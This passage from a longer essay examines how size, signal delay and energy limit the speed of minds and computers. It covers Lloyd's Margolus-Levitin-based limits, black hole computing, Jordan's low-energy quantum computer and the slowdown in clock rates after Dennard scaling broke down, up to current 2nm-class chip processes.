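A mind doesn't have to be small if most of its steps don't require signals to cross it. Fast local systems do most of the brain's processing, yet Sandberg notes that people feel like single minds. They often take conscious credit for actions that lower systems began several hundred milliseconds earlier, and they can feel unified even after losing the main connection between the two halves of the brain. He suggests that a much larger mind could have many more layers, each slower than the one below. The top layer would experience events as happening in real time because the faster layers would have already done most of the processing.

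The cost of delay in such a mind depends on how often it needs a signal from the far side. Let f be the fraction of steps that do. The average step then takes

t(1 + fS)

where t is the switching time and S the delay ratio, as before. With a ratio of 100 and one step in a hundred crossing the machine, the average step takes 2t. If every step had to cross, it would take 101t.

A planet-sized computer 12,000 kilometres wide, with steps of one nanosecond, has a ratio of crossing time to step time of 40 million. If one step in 40 million crossed the computer, a chain of steps would run at half the speed it would have with no delay. The chain could cross about 12 times a second, roughly as often as a person can react, with 40 million local steps between crossings. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* describes a civilisation built like this that finds the universe moving "at a convenient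 speed", although its individual members find it frozen.

Layered minds are a good answer to Wilczek, whose limit applies only to parts that must agree at every step. They also weaken the case for sub-atomic parts, because if few steps require a signal to cross the machine, shortening the crossing saves little time.

But a local module can't do the whole mind's thinking. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else, but the company contributes only the thinking it did months earlier, when it wrote its procedures and hired its staff. A large layered mind would likewise respond quickly to problems it had prepared for, but slowly to new ones that needed knowledge from many distant parts.

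The human brain also needs time to combine its signals. In LAist's *The secret advantage of being short*, the neuroscientist David Eagleman observes that a person touched on the nose and toe at once feels both touches together, even though the nose's signal reaches the brain first. He suggests that the brain may wait for the slowest signal, and that a window of about a tenth of a second lets it allow for its own delays. If so, a larger brain with equally slow nerves would have to wait longer before it could combine all its signals.

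The same physical delay would feel far longer to a faster mind. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* calculates that at a million times human speed, a long-distance message's round trip of about a quarter of a second would seem to take three days. If the waits become long enough, the parts may stop being one mind. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* compares this with early human history, when a message could take months to cross a continent, more than a billion times as long as a one-millisecond step in the brain. New ideas arose faster than they could spread, and languages split into dialects. A computer with picosecond steps would reach the same ratio if it were 300 kilometres wide. The comparison probably exaggerates the danger, since an optical cable carries far more information than a messenger on foot, and regular updates could keep distant parts similar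 even if they were always slightly out of date.

Some minds might choose to run more slowly. Hanson expects ems to prefer speeds at which they can talk without noticeable delays. He estimates that an em running at 1,000 times human speed could do this with someone up to 15 kilometres away. He thinks that as firms and cities grow, their fastest members would tend to slow down, which would let them talk easily with more people.

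## The case that energy sets the speed

The arguments for minds made of molecules or nucleons start from the distance a signal has to travel, while the physicist Seth Lloyd starts from energy. His 2000 paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculates the maximum speed at which a one-kilogram computer could run, without assuming what its parts are. A system's energy limits how quickly it can change, and therefore how many operations it can complete each second. The number and size of its parts don't affect that total. According to Science News' *Going to digital extremes*, Lloyd remarked that the limit would apply equally to vacuum tubes, transistors, and the quarks and gluons de Garis wants to compute with.

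If Lloyd is right, de Garis has mistaken the cause of speed. Smaller parts might well be faster, but only if each has more energy.

### The Margolus-Levitin bound

In quantum mechanics, a state with a definite energy E behaves like a clock hand that turns once every h/E seconds, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A single turning hand has no visible effect. To change, a system must combine at least two energies, whose hands turn at different rates and drift apart. Once the hands have drifted far enough to cancel out, the system is in a new state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the old one. A bit flipping from 0 to 1 is such a change.

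The simplest case combines two energies, 0 and 2E, in equal parts, so the average is E. The hand for energy 0 stands still, and the hand for 2E turns once every h/(2E) seconds. The two point in opposite directions after the moving hand makes half a turn, which takes h/(4E) seconds.

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that no system with the same average energy can do it sooner. Ng (2008), in *Spacetime foam*, repeats their proof, which takes only a few lines. Suppose the system has energy E_n with probability p_n, counting from the lowest energy it can have. After a time t, the overlap between its new state and its old one is

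overlap = Σ p_n cos(2πE_n t/h) − i Σ p_n sin(2πE_n t/h)

The two states are fully distinguishable when the overlap is zero, so both sums must be zero. The proof then uses an inequality that holds for every x from zero upwards:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Put 2πE_n t/h in place of x and average over all the energies. The cosines and the sines both average to zero, and the average of E_n is E. What remains is 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, or

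t ≥ h/4E

The E in this formula is the energy the system has, which it need not use up. Lloyd compares it to a loan that a computer can take from a battery, invest in an operation and return afterwards.

Brains and present-day chips are nowhere near this limit. The model network makes 10^15 steps a second, which by the formula requires only 1.7 × 10^-19 joules for the whole network, about the energy of one particle of infrared light. The bound starts to matter at much higher speeds. A component that switches in a femtosecond needs at least 1.7 × 10^-19 joules to itself, a sizeable fraction of the energy in a chemical bond. This fits Sandberg's estimate that molecular computers can't go much beyond 10^15 changes of state per second. To switch 100,000 times faster, each component would need 100,000 times as much energy.

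### Why the design makes no difference

Logic gates carry out a computer's elementary operations. A gate with energy E can complete at most 4E/h operations per second. If a designer divides the same energy equally among N gates, each has E/N and its maximum speed falls by a factor of N, so the maximum total is still 4E/h. Cao, Chen and Li (2008), in *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem*, point out that the total stays the same because average energies add up across the parts of a system. An older version of the limit uses the spread of a system's energy instead of its average, and spreads don't add in the same way.

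To find the largest possible total, Lloyd counts all the energy in the computer's mass, using E = mc². One kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules. HPCwire (2000) compares this to the output of all the world's nuclear power plants over 72 hours. Multiplying this energy by 4/h gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

That total limits throughput, but serial speed depends on how the designer divides the energy among the gates. A few gates with a lot of energy each can run a chain of dependent steps faster than many gates with a little each. Under the formula, a single gate using the whole kilogram's energy could flip every 2 × 10^-51 seconds. That is about 30 million times shorter than the Planck time, below which known physics stops working, so the formula can't be the only limit on serial speed.

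Lloyd also gives an example in which smaller distances do produce faster switching. Two charged particles can act as a logic gate because each one's state can affect the other through the electric force. The energy of that interaction is inversely proportional to the distance between them, so halving the distance doubles the energy, which halves the switching time. Light also crosses the gap in half the time, so the switching time stays at about 215 times the light-crossing time, whatever the distance.

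If engineers could bring the charges in a computer a million times closer together, its gates would switch a million times faster. De Garis could fairly cite this effect in his favour. But nearly all of the gain would come from the stronger interaction between the charges, because the signal path accounted for less than half a per cent of the original delay. Engineers would also have to find something that could hold the charges in place against the larger forces.

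### One kilogram in one litre

Lloyd's main example is a computer with the mass and volume of a laptop, one kilogram in one litre. Under the Margolus-Levitin bound, its energy limits its speed. To find its memory, Lloyd counts the states it could be in, because a machine with 2^m possible states can store m bits. Physicists call the logarithm of the number of states entropy, so the computer's entropy limits its memory.

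A solid object has relatively few possible states, since its atoms must stay roughly where they are. To have as much memory as possible, the computer would have to turn all its matter into radiation, a gas of light particles at about 590 million degrees. Lloyd says this would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and he doubts that anyone could control it. The computer would also have to give off about as much heat as the Sun does.

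Such a gas could hold 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Sharing 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second among them gives each bit 2.5 × 10^19 operations per second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the gas's ten centimetres, and each bit could change 8.5 billion times in that period. Lloyd rounds this delay ratio to 10^10. The human brain's ratio is somewhere between 1 and 33.

With a ratio this high, the machine would be extremely good at tasks it could divide into local pieces, but no better than a desktop computer at some others. If every step in a calculation needed a signal from the far side, the machine could complete only about three billion steps a second, an ordinary clock speed for a processor.

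Lloyd also considers a version that stays solid. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the computer used the natural electromagnetic interactions between nuclei and electrons to change them, each bit could take about 10^15 steps per second, for a total of 10^40. But at a transfer rate of 10^12 bits per second, reading and rewriting even a smaller memory of 10^23 bits would still take thousands of years.

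The solid computer and the gas have the same weight and volume, yet the gas is about 50 billion times faster in total, because it has two million times as many bits and each bit changes 25,000 times as often. Most of the energy in ordinary matter is in the mass of its particles and isn't used for computing, but the gas computes with that energy. This comparison is good evidence for Lloyd's view, because the gain doesn't require a smaller machine. The bits in the gas are also closer together, about four picometres apart on average, but that is a result of the energy available to the gas.

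### The same kilogram as a black hole

Lloyd then makes the computer smaller. In HPCwire's account, it shrinks to the size of a wallet, then a credit card, then a postage stamp, and keeps shrinking. Its mass stays the same, so its energy and total number of operations do too. At a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, about a trillionth of the width of a nucleon, its own gravity turns it into a black hole.

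Physicists can calculate a black hole's entropy from its surface area. A one-kilogram black hole has an entropy of 3.8 × 10^16 bits, about 38 for each component of the model network. Each bit takes 1.4 × 10^34 steps per second. A signal can travel around the hole to the opposite side in 1.6 × 10^-35 seconds, about a fifth of a step. The delay ratio is therefore 0.22, and any bit can affect any other within a single step. Lloyd argues from the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information fits into a region, that a computer made of anything else will always have a ratio above 1.

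No one knows whether a black hole could compute at all. Lloyd's suggestion relies on work in string theory, according to which a black hole processes the information that falls into it and returns it in the faint radiation it emits. A programmer would encode the problem in the matter that formed the hole and read the answer from that radiation. A one-kilogram black hole evaporates in about 10^-19 seconds, during which it could perform up to 10^32 operations.

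By the same scaling, a black hole with the model network's 10^15 bits would weigh about 160 grams, because a black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass. Each bit would take nearly 10^35 steps per second. The hole would last about 4 × 10^-22 seconds, long enough for tens of trillions of steps in a row. At the brain's pace of one step per millisecond, the same number of steps would take about a thousand years.

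These numbers give some support to Smart's idea that advanced minds end up in black holes, but not enough. The black hole performs no more operations in total than the litre of radiation and has about 600 trillion times less memory. It would suit only a mind that cares about finishing long chains of dependent steps and can manage with very little memory.

### Between the litre and the black hole

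The formula that Lloyd uses for the gas also covers the sizes in between. In a gas of massless particles, such as light, the energy is proportional to VT^4, where V is the volume and T the temperature. The entropy is proportional to VT^3. Eliminating the temperature gives

number of bits ∝ V^(1/4) × E^(3/4)

For a radius R, volume is proportional to R^3, so if the energy stays fixed, the number of bits varies as R^(3/4). The total number of steps per second doesn't change, so the steps per second for each bit vary as R^(-3/4). The crossing time is proportional to R, and multiplying it by this rate gives a delay ratio that varies as R^(1/4).

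If the computer becomes a million times narrower, it has about 32,000 times fewer bits, and each bit changes about 32,000 times as often. The table shows this machine beside Lloyd's three.

| One-kilogram computer | Width | Bits | Steps per bit per second | Total steps per second | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one litre | 10 cm | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^5 |
| Radiation, one litre | 10 cm | 2.1 × 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 8.5 × 10^9 |
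| Radiation, a million times narrower | 100 nm | 7 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^23 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3 × 10^8 |
| Black hole | 3 × 10^-27 m | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^34 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 0.22 |

Compression speeds up serial work by an amount that depends on the task. Steps that involve only neighbouring bits become 32,000 times faster. Steps that cross the whole machine become a million times faster, because the crossing takes almost all of their time. Throughput doesn't improve, and the machine loses memory.

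This differs greatly from de Garis's factor of 10^24, but he compared blocks of the same size, whereas Lloyd's scaling keeps the energy the same. A block of nuclear matter weighs about 8 × 10^13 times as much as a block of diamond of the same size, so it contains that many times as much energy. If both blocks ran at Lloyd's limit, the nuclear one would perform 8 × 10^13 times as many operations per second. That is far below 10^24 and below the 10^20 that de Garis's method gives with realistic distances between particles.

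A solid block of diamond, however, would fall short of the limit by a factor of at least ten billion, because most of its energy is not available for computing. If the nuclear block could somehow use all of its energy and the diamond used only as much as its chemical bonds can withstand, the ratio between them would be around 10^24, so energy doesn't rule out de Garis's number as a measure of throughput. But ten or more of those 24 powers of ten would have to come from releasing energy that goes unused in the diamond, and a block that released all of its energy would no longer be made of nucleons.

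The R^(3/4) rule describes a gas of massless particles and doesn't predict what happens when an engineer shrinks a chip or a crystal. It also leaves out the new kinds of particle that the gas produces as it gets hotter, but these add little memory. Lloyd calculates that 10,000 times as many kinds would give only ten times as many bits. The rule fails at the black hole's radius, where it gives about 10^12 bits but the hole has 3.8 × 10^16.

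Hsu (2007), in *Information, information processing and gravity*, describes the same jump in general terms. The entropy of ordinary matter that has not collapsed can't exceed roughly A^(3/4), where A is its surface area in the smallest natural units, while the entropy of a black hole is A/4. Hsu notes that one can interpret the difference as extra information carried by gravity itself. Ng calls the difference "baffling" and speculates that the microscopic constituents of black holes may follow different statistical rules from ordinary particles.

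### What gravity allows

Lloyd fixes the amount of energy and changes the size, whereas Hsu fixes the size of a region and asks how much computing could ever take place inside it. More energy allows more operations, but too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. Under the "hoop conjecture", proposed by the physicist Kip Thorne, this happens whenever the energy in a sphere exceeds an amount proportional to its radius. Since the rate of operations is proportional to energy, the greatest possible rate is also proportional to the radius.

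In ordinary units, the limit is about 4 × 10^77 operations per second for each metre of radius. Lloyd's one-kilogram black hole reaches this limit exactly. A brain-sized region could in principle support about 2 × 10^76 operations per second, roughly 10^61 times as many as the model network performs. Hsu calls such limits "incredibly weak" and says they are of more interest to theorists than to engineers.

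If a region becomes twice as wide, its limit doubles, but its volume rises eightfold, so the limit per unit of volume falls to a quarter. A designer could not beat the limit by filling a large region with small, dense computers, because together they would contain enough energy to collapse. Eight spheres of half the width could do four times as much in total as one large sphere, but they would have to stay far apart.

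As the extreme case, Ng treats the observable universe as a single computer and finds that it could have performed about 10^122 operations so far, on 10^92 bits if ordinary matter stores all the universe's information. That is about two trillion operations per bit per second, ten million times fewer than in Lloyd's litre.

A mind that wanted the greatest possible throughput should therefore be large. Serial speed is another matter, and Ng, in *Quantum Foam and Quantum Gravity Phenomenology*, derives a separate limit for it. Let I be the number of bits in a purely serial computer and ν the number of steps each bit takes per second. Energy requires that Iν be no more than about mc²/ħ, where ħ is h/2π, which favours a heavy machine. Gravity requires that ν be no more than about c³/Gm, where G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity, because a heavier machine must be larger to avoid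 collapse and signals then take longer to cross it. Multiplying the two removes the mass:

Iν² ≤ c⁵/ħG ≈ 10^86 per second squared

If a serial computer is already at the limit, giving it a hundred times more memory must therefore make it run at least ten times more slowly. With 10^15 bits, the fastest possible rate is between 10^35 and 10^36 steps per second. This estimate is rough, because Ng neglects factors of about 1 to 10 throughout and the argument uses an idealised clock, but it agrees well enough with the rate for the 160-gram black hole.

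### How firm is the limit?

Rolf Landauer, an IBM physicist who studied the limits of computing for decades, distrusted such calculations. In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), he recalls that researchers had often derived an "ultimate" limit with a few lines of arithmetic and been wrong. "All of the first answers have been misleading", he writes, including some of his own.

The best-known mistake was to think that every step of a computation must waste energy as heat. In the 1950s it seemed natural that each step must waste about kT of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, to stand out from random thermal motion. Others concluded from the uncertainty principle, which relates energy to time, that very fast steps must waste energy too. *Information is Physical* (Landauer, 1991) explains that neither conclusion holds. A computer has to release heat when it erases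 information, but Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that it can compute without erasing any. *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (Bennett and Landauer, 1985) describes a computer made of balls rolling through pipes filled with thick fluid. The slower the balls move, the less energy they lose to friction, and there is no minimum.

Landauer thought that people made these errors because they found one way to do something, calculated the energy it used and assumed that no other way could use less. For many years physicists believed that measuring a molecule's position must waste energy, because two respected researchers had each described a method that did, and hardly anyone asked whether a better method existed.

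Lloyd avoids the mistake about heat because his limit concerns the energy a computer has, and he accepts Bennett's result. He also relies on a theorem that covers every possible quantum system, so no better design can get around it. But the theorem is about the time a system takes to reach a distinguishable state. Lloyd assumes that each logical operation requires one such change, which is a separate claim of the kind Landauer warned about.

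Jordan (2017) shows in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that the claim is false in general. He describes a quantum computer that can complete any number of operations while passing through only about three distinguishable states.

Jordan starts from a design by Richard Feynman. The computer has bits that do the calculation and a clock, which is a row of quantum bits with a marker at one position. When the marker moves forward a place, the computer carries out the next operation, and when it moves back, the computer undoes the last one. The marker travels along the row much as a free particle travels along a line.

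A quantum particle can be spread over many positions at once, and Jordan starts the marker as a wave covering about as many positions as there are operations to perform. A long, smooth wave has very little energy. When it moves forward one position, the computer performs another operation, but the wave still overlaps almost completely with where it was, so the computer's state has hardly changed. Similarly, a long train can pass a thousand railway sleepers before it clears the track it stood on. Jordan adds idle positions at both ends of the row so that the wave starts where no work has been done and finishes where all of it has. In his worked example, a measurement at the end finds the completed answer at least 88 per cent of the time.

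The whole calculation takes about as long as the theorem requires for flipping one bit at that energy. A calculation with a million operations can therefore run very roughly a million times faster than Lloyd's formula allows, and longer calculations can exceed the limit by more. Jordan explains that the operations still happen in order, although the time of each one is very uncertain, because the uncertainties are all correlated. The tenth operation, for example, always follows the ninth.

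This is a serious objection to Lloyd's general principle, but it does less damage to his figure for one kilogram. Jordan's computer runs at a modest speed on less and less energy, rather than at unlimited speed. To make it faster without adding energy to the wave, he would have to strengthen the forces between its parts, and he leaves open whether some other design could avoid that. His basic clock also needs at least one quantum bit for every operation. In a real machine those bits would have mass, and Lloyd counts all the energy in a computer's mass. The construction gives no reason to think that an actual kilogram could exceed 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but the theorem no longer rules this out.

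In practice, a wave with so little energy might also be easy to disturb, and Jordan says it is not known whether such a computer could correct the errors caused by noise and imperfect parts.

The black-hole figures are also weak because they apply the theorem where gravity is strong. Cao and colleagues argue that Lloyd's extension of the theorem to gravitating systems gives wrong results for some of those systems, including the early universe when radiation dominated. They propose a replacement but say they can't derive it from first principles without a quantum theory of gravity. Lloyd says that only such a theory could settle whether his black-hole limits are attainable.

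Jordan expects a limit on computer speed to return once physicists add other facts about the world. He suggests a maximum density of quantum bits and a maximum signal speed. If a volume can hold only so many bits, neighbouring bits must be some minimum distance apart, and no operation that involves two of them can finish before a signal has crossed the gap. For atoms packed as in diamond, the crossing takes about 10^-18 seconds, which is Sandberg's figure, however much energy the computer has. An operation on two typical bits in a large machine takes longer, in proportion to the machine's width. These distances, which de Garis and Wilczek began with, still limit a computer's speed, so energy can't replace size as the only thing that sets it.

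## What happened to speed as transistors shrank

Chipmakers have been shrinking transistors for more than fifty years, and this is the only long test so far of whether smaller components make a faster machine. For about the first thirty years, smaller transistors did make chips faster. Since the mid-2000s, chips have kept gaining transistors, but their clock rates (cycles per second) have hardly risen.

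### Dennard's rules

A transistor is a switch. A voltage on its gate lets current flow through a channel underneath, and that current charges the gate of the next transistor. The switching time is mostly the time this charging takes.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink a transistor without spoiling it. The designer divides every length by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate. The designer also divides the voltages by k, and adds k times as many impurity atoms to each volume of silicon. The rest follows in steps:

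1. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and electrons move through the channel at the same speed as before.
2. A gate's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the insulator's thickness. It falls by k.
3. The charge needed to switch the gate is capacitance times voltage, so it falls by k^2.
4. The current falls by k. Delivering k^2 times less charge with k times less current takes k times less time.
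5. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses k^2 times less. It also takes up k^2 times less area, which leaves the power per unit of area unchanged.
6. The energy of each switch is power times switching time, so it falls by k^3.

Dennard's team used k = 5 as its example. The channel shrank from 5 micrometres to 1, the insulator from 100 nanometres to 20, and the voltage that turns the transistor on from 2 volts to 0.4. The team built transistors of both sizes and found that their current curves matched after a fivefold change of scale, although electrons moved about 10 per cent less easily in the smaller ones. They calculated the gain in circuit speed from these results but did not measure it.

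Each new generation of chips typically shrank the transistors' dimensions by a factor k of about 1.4, which doubled their density. For example, a chip with 100 million transistors might run at 1.4 volts and 1 gigahertz and use 50 watts. Its successor would fit 200 million transistors in the same area, run at 1 volt and 1.4 gigahertz, and have 2.8 times the throughput, while still using 50 watts.

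This resembles de Garis's multiplication, with k^3 in place of k^4 because chips are flat. But Dennard's transistors were faster because they had less charge to move, whereas de Garis credits the shorter distance that light must travel. Light crosses a 5-micrometre channel in 17 femtoseconds, a tiny fraction of the nanosecond or more that circuits took to switch in 1974.

Transistors could become faster while using less energy because they are still very far from the Margolus-Levitin bound. If a modern transistor has about 10^-16 joules available for a switch, the bound would let it change state in about 2 × 10^-18 seconds. It takes around a picosecond, roughly 600,000 times longer.

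### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard and colleagues noticed that shrinking a transistor doesn't make it switch off more sharply. When the gate voltage drops below the threshold that turns the transistor on, some current still leaks through, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to get past the barrier. At room temperature, cutting this leakage tenfold requires lowering the gate voltage by at least 60 millivolts in an ordinary transistor of any size.

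Real transistors need more voltage. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) gives an example in which reducing the current a hundredfold takes about 160 millivolts, or 80 for each factor of ten. At that rate, a transistor with a 2-volt threshold has room for 25 tenfold reductions between the threshold and zero, and one with a 0.4-volt threshold has room for five. Another fivefold shrink would lower the threshold to 0.08 volts, leaving room for only one, so the transistor would still pass a tenth of its threshold current when it was supposed to be off.

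Dennard's team also considered dividing the temperature by k. For k = 5, the chip would have to run at about 60 degrees above absolute zero. They pointed out that cold silicon conducts so differently that their other rules would fail.

Chipmakers didn't follow the voltage rule closely even before this became a problem. According to Horowitz and colleagues, processors ran at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. The voltage then fell in proportion to the size of a chip's features until the 130-nanometre generation, when it was about 1.3 volts. After that it fell slowly, if at all. Two decades later, Intel still tests its newest transistors at 0.75 volts.

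Suppose the voltage stays at 1.4 volts. The successor to the 50-watt chip in the example again has 200 million transistors, but each switch uses only 1.4 times less energy, instead of 2.7 times less. At 1.4 gigahertz, the new chip would use 100 watts. To stay at 50 watts with every transistor as busy as before, it would have to run at 0.7 gigahertz, which is slower than the original chip.

Designers had also used up much of the available cooling. Horowitz and colleagues found that clock rates had roughly doubled with each generation, faster than transistors improved, partly because engineers put less work into each cycle. Power per unit of area had risen thirtyfold in about twenty years. In October 2004 Intel cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, and the following year it began selling chips with two processors.

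| Year | Processor | Highest clock rate | Transistors per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 0.74 megahertz | 190 |
| 1989 | Intel 486, first version | 25 megahertz | 7,000 |
| 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 | 3.8 gigahertz | 1.1 million |
| 2020 | Apple M1 | 3.2 gigahertz | 130 million |
| 2026 | Intel Panther Lake | about 5 gigahertz | about 225 million (memory only) |

The last density is an estimate. *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (VLSI Symposium, 2026) lists a TSMC memory that stores 37.4 million bits per square millimetre, with six transistors per bit. Intel's memory cells are the same size, but a whole processor is less dense than its memory.

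Between 1971 and 2004, clock rate rose about 5,000-fold and density about 6,000-fold. Under Dennard's rules, clock rate should rise only with the square root of density, or about 77-fold. The rest came from better designs, shorter cycles that each did less work, and the years of constant voltage, when stronger electric fields moved electrons faster. The rise in clock rate therefore overstates how much speed came from shrinking. When each cycle does less work, a chain of dependent steps also takes more cycles, so it doesn't finish proportionally sooner.

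After 2004 the difference went the other way. By 2020 density had grown about 120-fold, which by the same rule should have produced a processor running at more than 40 gigahertz. The M1 ran at 3.2, and even the fastest desktop processors reach only about 6 gigahertz in short bursts. (Processors have improved in other ways since 2004, mainly by doing more work in each cycle.)

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to increase throughput. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that in a simple 90-nanometre circuit, a small increase in speed required about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. Two slow processors can therefore do the same work as one fast one using less energy, if the work can be split between them.

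Smaller transistors made faster chips as long as the energy of each switch fell quickly enough to offset the extra transistors and the higher clock rate. Once the voltage stopped falling, the energy fell too slowly, and shrinking transistors no longer made chips faster. De Garis's progression from "microtech" to femtotechnology requires components to keep getting faster as they shrink by many more powers of ten. Yet under the Margolus-Levitin bound, components that switch faster than any molecule would need more energy.

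### Why thinner wires are slower

Transistors cause only part of the delay. A signal also has to charge the wire it travels along, and the time this takes depends on the wire's resistance multiplied by its capacitance.

If every dimension of a wire shrinks by a factor of k, its cross-section falls by k^2 and its length by k, so its resistance rises by k. Its capacitance falls by k, and the two changes cancel. Dennard and colleagues saw in 1974 that the shrunken wire would be no faster than the original, while the transistors at its ends would be k times faster. A wire that still has to cross the whole chip stays the same length, so its resistance rises by k^2 while its capacitance hardly changes, and the signal takes k^2 times longer.

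Consider a copper wire one millimetre long and 100 nanometres wide and high. Copper's resistivity is 1.7 × 10^-8 ohm-metres, so the resistance is

(1.7 × 10^-8 × 10^-3) / (10^-7 × 10^-7) = 1,700 ohms

A one-millimetre wire typically has a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads. Multiplying this by the wire's resistance gives 340 picoseconds, but because both are spread along the wire, the delay is only about 0.4 times that, or 140 picoseconds. Light covers the same distance in 3.3 picoseconds.

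| Width and height of wire | Resistance of 1 mm | Delay over 1 mm | Compared with light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nanometres | 1,700 ohms | 140 picoseconds | 40 times slower |
| 50 nanometres | 6,800 ohms | 540 picoseconds | 160 times slower |
| 20 nanometres | 42,500 ohms | 3,400 picoseconds | 1,000 times slower |

At 5 gigahertz a cycle lasts 200 picoseconds, so a signal on the thinnest of these wires would need 17 cycles to travel one millimetre. A real wire this thin would be even slower. Electrons in copper travel about 40 nanometres between collisions, and in a narrower wire they often hit the sides, which raises the resistivity.

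The delay also grows with the square of the length, so the same 20-nanometre wire would carry a signal 10 micrometres in only about a third of a picosecond. For longer distances, engineers use thicker wires in a chip's upper layers and divide them into sections with amplifiers in between. Even so, a signal takes about 15 times as long as light would to cross the older chip described in *CLIP-3D*.

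Changing a chip's wires alone can now make it faster. Intel (2026) says that moving the power supply wires to the back of the chip leaves more room for signals on the front and allows clock rates up to 6 per cent higher. It has also tested ruthenium wires separated by air gaps, which have up to about 35 per cent less capacitance than its copper wires.

These delays affect all three views of small minds. De Garis's calculation and Wilczek's inch per step both assume signals travel at the speed of light, but signals fall further below that speed as wires shrink along with transistors. Making a whole machine smaller would still shorten its longest connections, whereas filling a machine of the same size with smaller parts and thinner wires could slow the signals between its far ends.

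### What a "2-nanometre" chip measures

Chipmakers name each manufacturing process after a length. The name once referred to a real dimension, such as the length of a gate or half the spacing between wires, but a smaller number now means only a newer process. Intel's latest process, 18A, is named for 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nanometres, but according to Wccftech its gates repeat every 50 nanometres and its most closely packed wires every 32.

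Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC began volume production of its competing process, N2, in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC has been less open about N2's dimensions. In *IEDM 2025*, Scotten Jones, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, complained that TSMC's main paper on N2 gave no spacings or memory-cell size, and called it a marketing paper (Jones, 2025). *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (Lapedus) reports that TSMC later gave the cell size at another conference.

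| Process | Production | Speed gain at the same power | Density gain | Memory cell, in square micrometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | late 2025 | 15% over the 3-nanometre generation | more than 15% | 0.021 |
| Intel 18A | late 2025 | more than 15% over Intel 3 | 30% | 0.021 |
| Intel 18A-P | early production, June 2026 | 9% over 18A | same spacings as 18A | not published |
| TSMC A16 | late 2026 or 2027 | 8–10% over N2P, an improved N2 | 8–10% | not published |
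| TSMC A14 | planned for 2028 | 10–15% over N2 | about 20% | below 0.017 |

The date for A16 is uncertain. The VLSI Symposium gives the end of 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reports that production has slipped to 2027. The figures for A14 come from IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), a Chinese report on a paper that TSMC plans to present on 12 December. Customers can already design for A14, and Shilov's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) gives its speed gain over N2P as 14 per cent.

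Little of this speed comes from smaller dimensions. If N2 fits about 15 per cent more transistors into the same area, its lengths have shrunk by only about 7 per cent, and under Dennard's rules it would be 7 per cent faster. The actual gain is twice that, largely because the gate in its new transistors surrounds thin sheets of silicon and controls the current better. Intel's 18A-P is a clearer case because it is 9 per cent faster than 18A with the same gate spacing and cell heights. Intel attributes the improvement to changes such as lower-resistance contacts and strained silicon, which lets current flow more easily.

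The memory inside processors, called SRAM, has hardly shrunk since 2020. Each cell uses six transistors to store one bit. TSMC's smallest cell measured 0.027 square micrometres in its 7-nanometre generation and 0.021 in the 5-nanometre generation of 2020. It stayed about that size through the next two generations, and the A14 generation would be the first since then to reduce it, according to 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026). At the density of TSMC's newest memory, storing one bit for each component of the model network would take about 27 square metres of silicon.

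Chipmakers are also preparing to stack transistors on top of one another, which adds density without making them narrower. Samsung has built such stacks with gates 42 nanometres apart, and Intel has built them with gates 45 apart.

At 15 per cent per generation, a million-fold increase in speed would take 99 generations. Even if Dennard's rules held again, from Intel's 50-nanometre spacing down to the 0.18 nanometres between atoms in diamond, transistors would become only about 280 times faster.

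### Smaller and faster switches in the laboratory

Researchers have made some parts of a transistor as small as an atom. Fuechsle and colleagues (2012), in *A single-atom transistor*, used the tip of a scanning microscope to place one phosphorus atom between electrodes in a silicon crystal. Electrons passed through the atom one at a time, and the energy needed to add an electron closely matched the known value for phosphorus in ordinary silicon. The device worked only near absolute zero, and the electrodes around the atom took up tens of nanometres.

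Other researchers have shrunk the gate. Desai and colleagues (2016), in *MoS2 transistors with 1-nanometer gate lengths*, used a carbon nanotube one nanometre wide as the gate for a thin layer of molybdenum disulphide. Their transistor needed about 65 millivolts to reduce the current tenfold, close to the 60-millivolt limit. Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical MoS2 transistors with sub-1-nm gate lengths*, reduced the gate length to 0.34 nanometres by using the edge of a sheet of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. Their best device needed 117 millivolts for the same tenfold reduction. It could still reduce the current about 100,000-fold, but would need a higher voltage than a good silicon transistor to do so.

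These experiments tested how well very small transistors turn off, and gave no evidence that they switch faster. A transistor with a tiny gate is also not necessarily tiny overall. The research centre imec has used factory equipment to make transistors with similarly thin channels. Their contacts are 50 nanometres apart, the same as the gate spacing in Intel's silicon.

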